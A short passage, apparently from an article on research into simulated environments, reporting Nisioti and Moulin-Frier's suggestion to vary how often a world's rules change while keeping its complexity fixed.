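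Nisioti and Moulin-Frier suggest also varying how fast the environment changes. A researcher could keep the worlds equally complex and change their rules every hundred, thousand or million steps.
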